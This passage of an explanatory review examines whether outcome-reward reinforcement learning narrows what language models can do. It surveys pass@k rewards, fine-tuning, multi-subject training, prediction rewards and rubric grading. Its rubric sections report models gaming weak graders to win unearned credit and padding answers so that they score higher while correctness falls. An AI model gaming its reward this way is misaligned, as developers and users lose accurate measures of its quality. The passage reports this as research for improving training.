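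Suppose training could adjust the success rate p on each problem separately. As in the toy model, a small push changes p at the rate p(1 − p). The same push changes pass@k at that rate multiplied by k(1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup>, the rate at which pass@k rises with p.

| Success rate on one try | Push when rewarding pass@1 | Push when rewarding pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.136 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.138 |
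| 95% | 0.048 | almost 0 |

The ordinary reward gives a problem the model solves 30% of the time about ten times as strong a training signal as one it solves 2% of the time. Rewarding pass@8 instead makes the two signals nearly equal, and training almost stops on a problem the model has mastered.

Several groups have designed rewards along these lines. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested a related idea by choosing which problems the model learned from. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's level. Updating on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the drop grew with the success rate. Since every answer in the first case was wrong, the benefit must have come from making those answers less likely, which made others more likely.

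They then built a method that estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k and concentrates training on the problems that can add the most. On two hard tests, it did better on average than the base model at every k they measured, while standard RL methods did worse than the base model at large k. This method also rewards only outcomes, so outcome reward doesn't necessarily reduce the range of solutions a model can find. But a reward for pass@k still can't reinforce a right answer that never appears in the samples. Yu (2025), whom Chen, Zheng and colleagues cite, argues that pass@k is more useful for diagnosing a lack of exploration than as a training target.

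In Yang's controlled comparison, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written solutions was another way to keep the range of solutions a model can find. Four copies of a small Qwen model learned by GRPO from 8,000 problems, and a fifth learned by SFT from written solutions to 1,405 of them. On 3,000 new problems, the best-studied GRPO copy gained 23 points on the first try and the SFT copy gained 12. With 4,096 tries, the GRPO copies solved between 10 and 17 fewer problems than the base model, a difference small enough to be chance, although one copy had a statistically reliable loss with fewer tries. The SFT copy solved 24 more than the base model. Written solutions can introduce methods that the model would hardly ever have tried, which a reward for the final answer can't do.

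### New theorems and first attempts

By late 2026, AI models had proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP and VNP are different (discussed in Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The question had been open since the 1970s. The theorem implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large grids of numbers. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match a four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as reported by GeekRadar (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026).

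These results show that training with outcome rewards doesn't always prevent a model from finding something new. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model that helped solve long-open problems, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment. But the developers have disclosed little about how they trained these systems, so we can't tell how much of the ability came from the reward. We also don't know how often the models failed. Because a computer can check a formal proof, a model needs only one success in thousands of tries, and a model with a wider range of solutions might have needed fewer tries or proved more.

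Models look less impressive at research that has no proof checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

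Rewarding a model for being right the first time might teach it to stick with its first attempt, but so might training it only to imitate finished reports, which seldom include discarded drafts. Epoch AI tested finished products, not copies of a model from before and after RL, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

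## Does rewarding a wider range of things keep understanding broad?

Some of the remedies described so far worked by making success depend on more things. Phan's model could still locate objects when it also practised locating them, Shi's models learned to abstain when some of their problems had no answer, and people who had to name each object they found remembered the objects almost as well as the control group. In each case, though, someone had to think of what to add. If rewarding a wide enough range of tasks also protected abilities nobody had thought of, that would suggest narrowing comes from rewarding too few outcomes, not from rewarding outcomes as such.

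### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger needs perception to pick out good nuts, planning to choose where to hide them, memory to find them again and some social skill to keep thieves away. On this view, the squirrel can develop these abilities without a separate reward for each.

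The main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward given only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them and discovered new opening sequences. Its reward was as simple as any in RLVR, but a weakness in any part of the game could make it lose. By this argument, RL on mathematics problems leaves many abilities untrained because the problems don't require them.

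TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues support it by asserting that known solutions are consistent with it. The vagueness matters most in the phrase "rich enough", because if an agent fails to develop some ability, a defender can always reply that its environment didn't demand it. An agent may also need an ability without acquiring it. Silver and colleagues only conjecture that trial and error would find the abilities, and a language model that almost never succeeds at a task gets almost nothing to learn from.

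### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes part of this argument precise. It defines a world model as the probability of each possible next state, given the environment's current state and the agent's action. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can have several steps, and the number of steps is its depth. For example, fetching a key, then opening a door, then reaching an office is a goal of depth three.

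Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can observe its choices could then work out any transition probability P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which half it pursues. In a simplified example, a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent's first action commits it to having the door open either at most k times in ten pushes or more than k times. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is six and "at most k" when k is seven. This switching point reveals that the door opens about 70% of the time.

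| Greatest goal depth (n) | Success compared with the best agent | Largest possible error for the door |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.68 |
| 11 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.06 |

Even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough, but this guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event happens 0.1% of the time, the estimate of the agent in the third row could be off by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability, so a generally competent agent can still know nothing useful about rare events.

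The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- The limit on failure holds for goals with more than one step. The proof needs only a particular set of n such goals, not every possible one.

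Language models working as agents rarely see the whole state, and they usually choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments, randomness and less general agents. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in an invented environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

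An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs much less. It has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, it should push, whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities, so it can be optimal without a world model.

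A mathematics answer may take thousands of tokens, so RLVR doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted agents. But the theorem is of little use when a model writes an answer without tools, because the model's environment is then the text so far, and the effect of adding a token is obvious. The theorem also assumes an agent that is already competent at many goals. It doesn't show that rewarding some goals makes an agent competent at others, and Lampinen's maze agents mostly weren't competent at goals they hadn't been rewarded for.

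### Training on several subjects

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice on some tasks helps with others. They built Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what code would do without running it) and tables of data. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, and then on all six sets together.

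Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose readily after training on other subjects, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only after training on them directly. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar order. Almost any training helped mathematics, while science benefited less and logic and puzzles hardly benefited at all.

Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining, which covers mathematics, programming and science heavily, so RL on almost anything can draw out those skills. If so, transfer from one of these subjects to another is weak evidence that the model has learned a general principle. Even random rewards raised some Qwen models' mathematics scores. Training on other subjects also raised scores less on hard mathematics and programming tests than on easy ones.

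The model trained on all six subjects did about as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone, so the subjects didn't seriously interfere with one another. Narrowing the range of problems within one subject, however, did lower some scores. Compared with training on mathematics of mixed difficulty, training on mostly hard problems raised the score on a competition exam from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on a simple programming test from 82.3 to 73.1. Both runs used the same kind of reward, so unless the difference is due to chance, the choice of problems must explain it. The decline wasn't consistent across other tests, since the score on one test on tables fell by 3.0 points and the score on another rose by 3.5.

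Cheng and colleagues then trained models of the same two sizes on all of Guru. The table compares the seven-billion-parameter model with two others that started from the same base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero specialises in mathematics, and General-Reasoner mainly in science and mathematics.

| Test | Subject in Guru? | Guru | Open-Reasoner-Zero | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | Yes | 77.3 | 80.8 | 70.4 |
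| Programming (HumanEval) | Yes | 82.6 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| Logic (Zebra Puzzle) | Yes | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tables (HiTab) | Yes | 74.2 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | No | 35.8 | 32.7 | 39.6 |
| Mixed tasks (LiveBench) | No | 18.6 | 12.6 | 19.8 |

Guru's very large lead on logic puzzles shows the value of practising them. On the two tests outside Guru's subjects, General-Reasoner did slightly better than Guru, although it had trained on fewer kinds of task. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, which did not include a General-Reasoner, Guru came first on both outside tests, though by only 0.2 points on IFEval. Broader training therefore added the skills it covered, but there was much less evidence that it helped with others.

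Variety may still help more than quantity. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a Llama model was trained on either 25,000 real programming contest problems or 20,000 synthetic ones of four kinds. The synthetic set improved its mathematics more despite being smaller, though the sets differed in more than variety. Averages can also hide losses. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several subjects with one trained only on mathematics, giving each 64 tries at 30 exam problems. The broader model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, but the broader training evidently didn't help on every problem.

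### Changing what the model reads

Breadth can also come from the input. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a Llama model to act in one of four simulated settings (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a laboratory) and tested it in the other three. In their early experiments, success in the unseen settings fell as the model improved in the one it was trained in.

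Liu and colleagues then added small amounts of irrelevant detail to the model's training inputs, without changing the task or the reward, and the model became more robust in other settings. Training on the box puzzle also prepared the model for the laboratory tasks better than training on the household tasks did, even though the household tasks look far more like laboratory work. They suggest that a description full of detail forces a model to pick out what matters. If they are right, some narrowing comes from training inputs in which nearly everything is useful, and developers could reduce it without rewarding anything new.

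### More tasks or a different reward?

Guru widened the range of tasks but still rewarded only right answers. *Where and What to Reward?* separated the effect of the tasks from the effect of the reward by training copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. The table shows how often a judge preferred each copy's conversational replies to a reference model's, corrected for length. The starting model scored 4.3%.

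| Training prompts | Reward for the final answer | Reward model scores the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Open-ended conversation | Not possible | 61.2% |

Training on more subjects added 5.2 points when the reward covered only the final answer and 13.5 points when it covered the whole reply. Changing the reward made little difference on mathematics problems, probably because good answers to them differ less in ways a reader would care about. General-Reasoner, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects with a reward for the final answer, reached only 30.3%. More tasks can't teach a model qualities that the reward never measures, and a broader reward has little effect if the tasks don't involve those qualities.

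All these copies improved, so the table shows how widely each kind of training helped and gives no evidence of lost ability. The judge was also a language model, so it may share some of the reward model's preferences.

### Rewarding predictions of what happens next

A model that acts in an environment receives information after every step, but a reward for finishing the task uses that information only if it affects success. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes RWML, a method that rewards the model for predicting that information.

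The model first attempts tasks and records what happens. In ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, it might go to a side table and read that the table holds a mug, a pepper shaker and a tomato. In training, the model sees the history and the action, reasons about the likely result and writes a prediction. A second model turns the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The prediction gets a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the model. Training leaves out most of the easiest examples, and the model gets no signal during this stage about whether it completed a task.

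The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld and in τ²-Bench, where the model acts as a customer service agent. The two tests used different Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SFT on what happened next | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| SFT on what happened next, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
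| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict helped the models act even before they received any reward for success. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, because a control that rewarded only correct formatting, with the same data and amount of training, reached just 15.1% and 32.2%. In ALFWorld, the share of actions that were invalid or wasteful fell from 59% to 39%.

RWML also caused less forgetting than SFT on the same data. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the model trained in ALFWorld lost 2.38 points with RWML and 10.10 with SFT. The stronger model trained on τ²-Bench lost less than a point with either method. This fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training preserves old abilities, but the SFT models learned to write the next state without reasoning first, which may have caused some of the forgetting. The forgetting test didn't include a model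 trained only to complete tasks, so we can't tell whether rewarding predictions preserves old abilities better than an ordinary outcome reward does.

RWML's reward is still a pass or fail for a final result, but details of the environment now affect whether the model passes, as if the toy model's reward depended on cue D. RWML's success is therefore evidence that the choice of target causes at least some of the narrowing. The method can still miss details, since a prediction that leaves out the tomato might be close enough to pass. It also depends on the starting model. The weaker Qwen model struggled to turn better predictions into better decisions on τ²-Bench.

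### Scoring several qualities at once

For questions with no single right answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. For a question about headaches, a rubric might give 5 points for stating a safe dose, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for advising when to see a doctor. A language model checks the answer against each item, and an answer that meets the first two earns 8 out of 10. Rubrics look like a direct remedy for a narrow reward.

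In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. With a weak grader, the model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. Early in the medical run, three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly awarded credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

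But even with the stronger grader, the medical answers got worse in ways the rubric missed. When the three leading models judged answers with the rubric, they chose the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded an answer for containing something, so adding material often raised the score and adding a mistake rarely lowered it.

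The gains did carry over to HealthBench, a medical test whose rubrics doctors wrote. But HealthBench also gives most of its points for including things, and judges who compared answers to its questions without a rubric again favoured the original model. These judges were language models, and each setting had only one training run. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found much the same in medical consultations, using two sizes of model and several runs, with coverage rising by 5 points and appropriateness falling by 28.

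Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on questions drawn from scientific documents, with a grader that could see the source passage. The model's score on new rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, and its scores also rose on four test sets unrelated to the documents.

| Test | Before | After |
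|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Main) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| Harder subset of the same (GPQA Diamond) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The science questions have four options, so the starting model's score was no better than guessing, and some of its gain may have come from learning to give a readable answer. The result also comes from a single run, but nothing in it suggests that the rubric narrowed the model's abilities. The two studies are compatible, because tests that mark only the final choice can't detect the padding and stray errors that Mahmoud's judges objected to.

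Like the teacher's bonus, a rubric that adds up points can encourage neglect of whatever earns no points, and even of something on the list. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities consistently got worse as the total score rose. They compared answers against each other on each quality separately, which made the improvements more stable. They also used an overall preference score to find qualities that the rubric had left out, which generally produced better answers. Both remedies kept the reward but changed what it measured, which again suggests that the choice of target is a cause of the narrowing.
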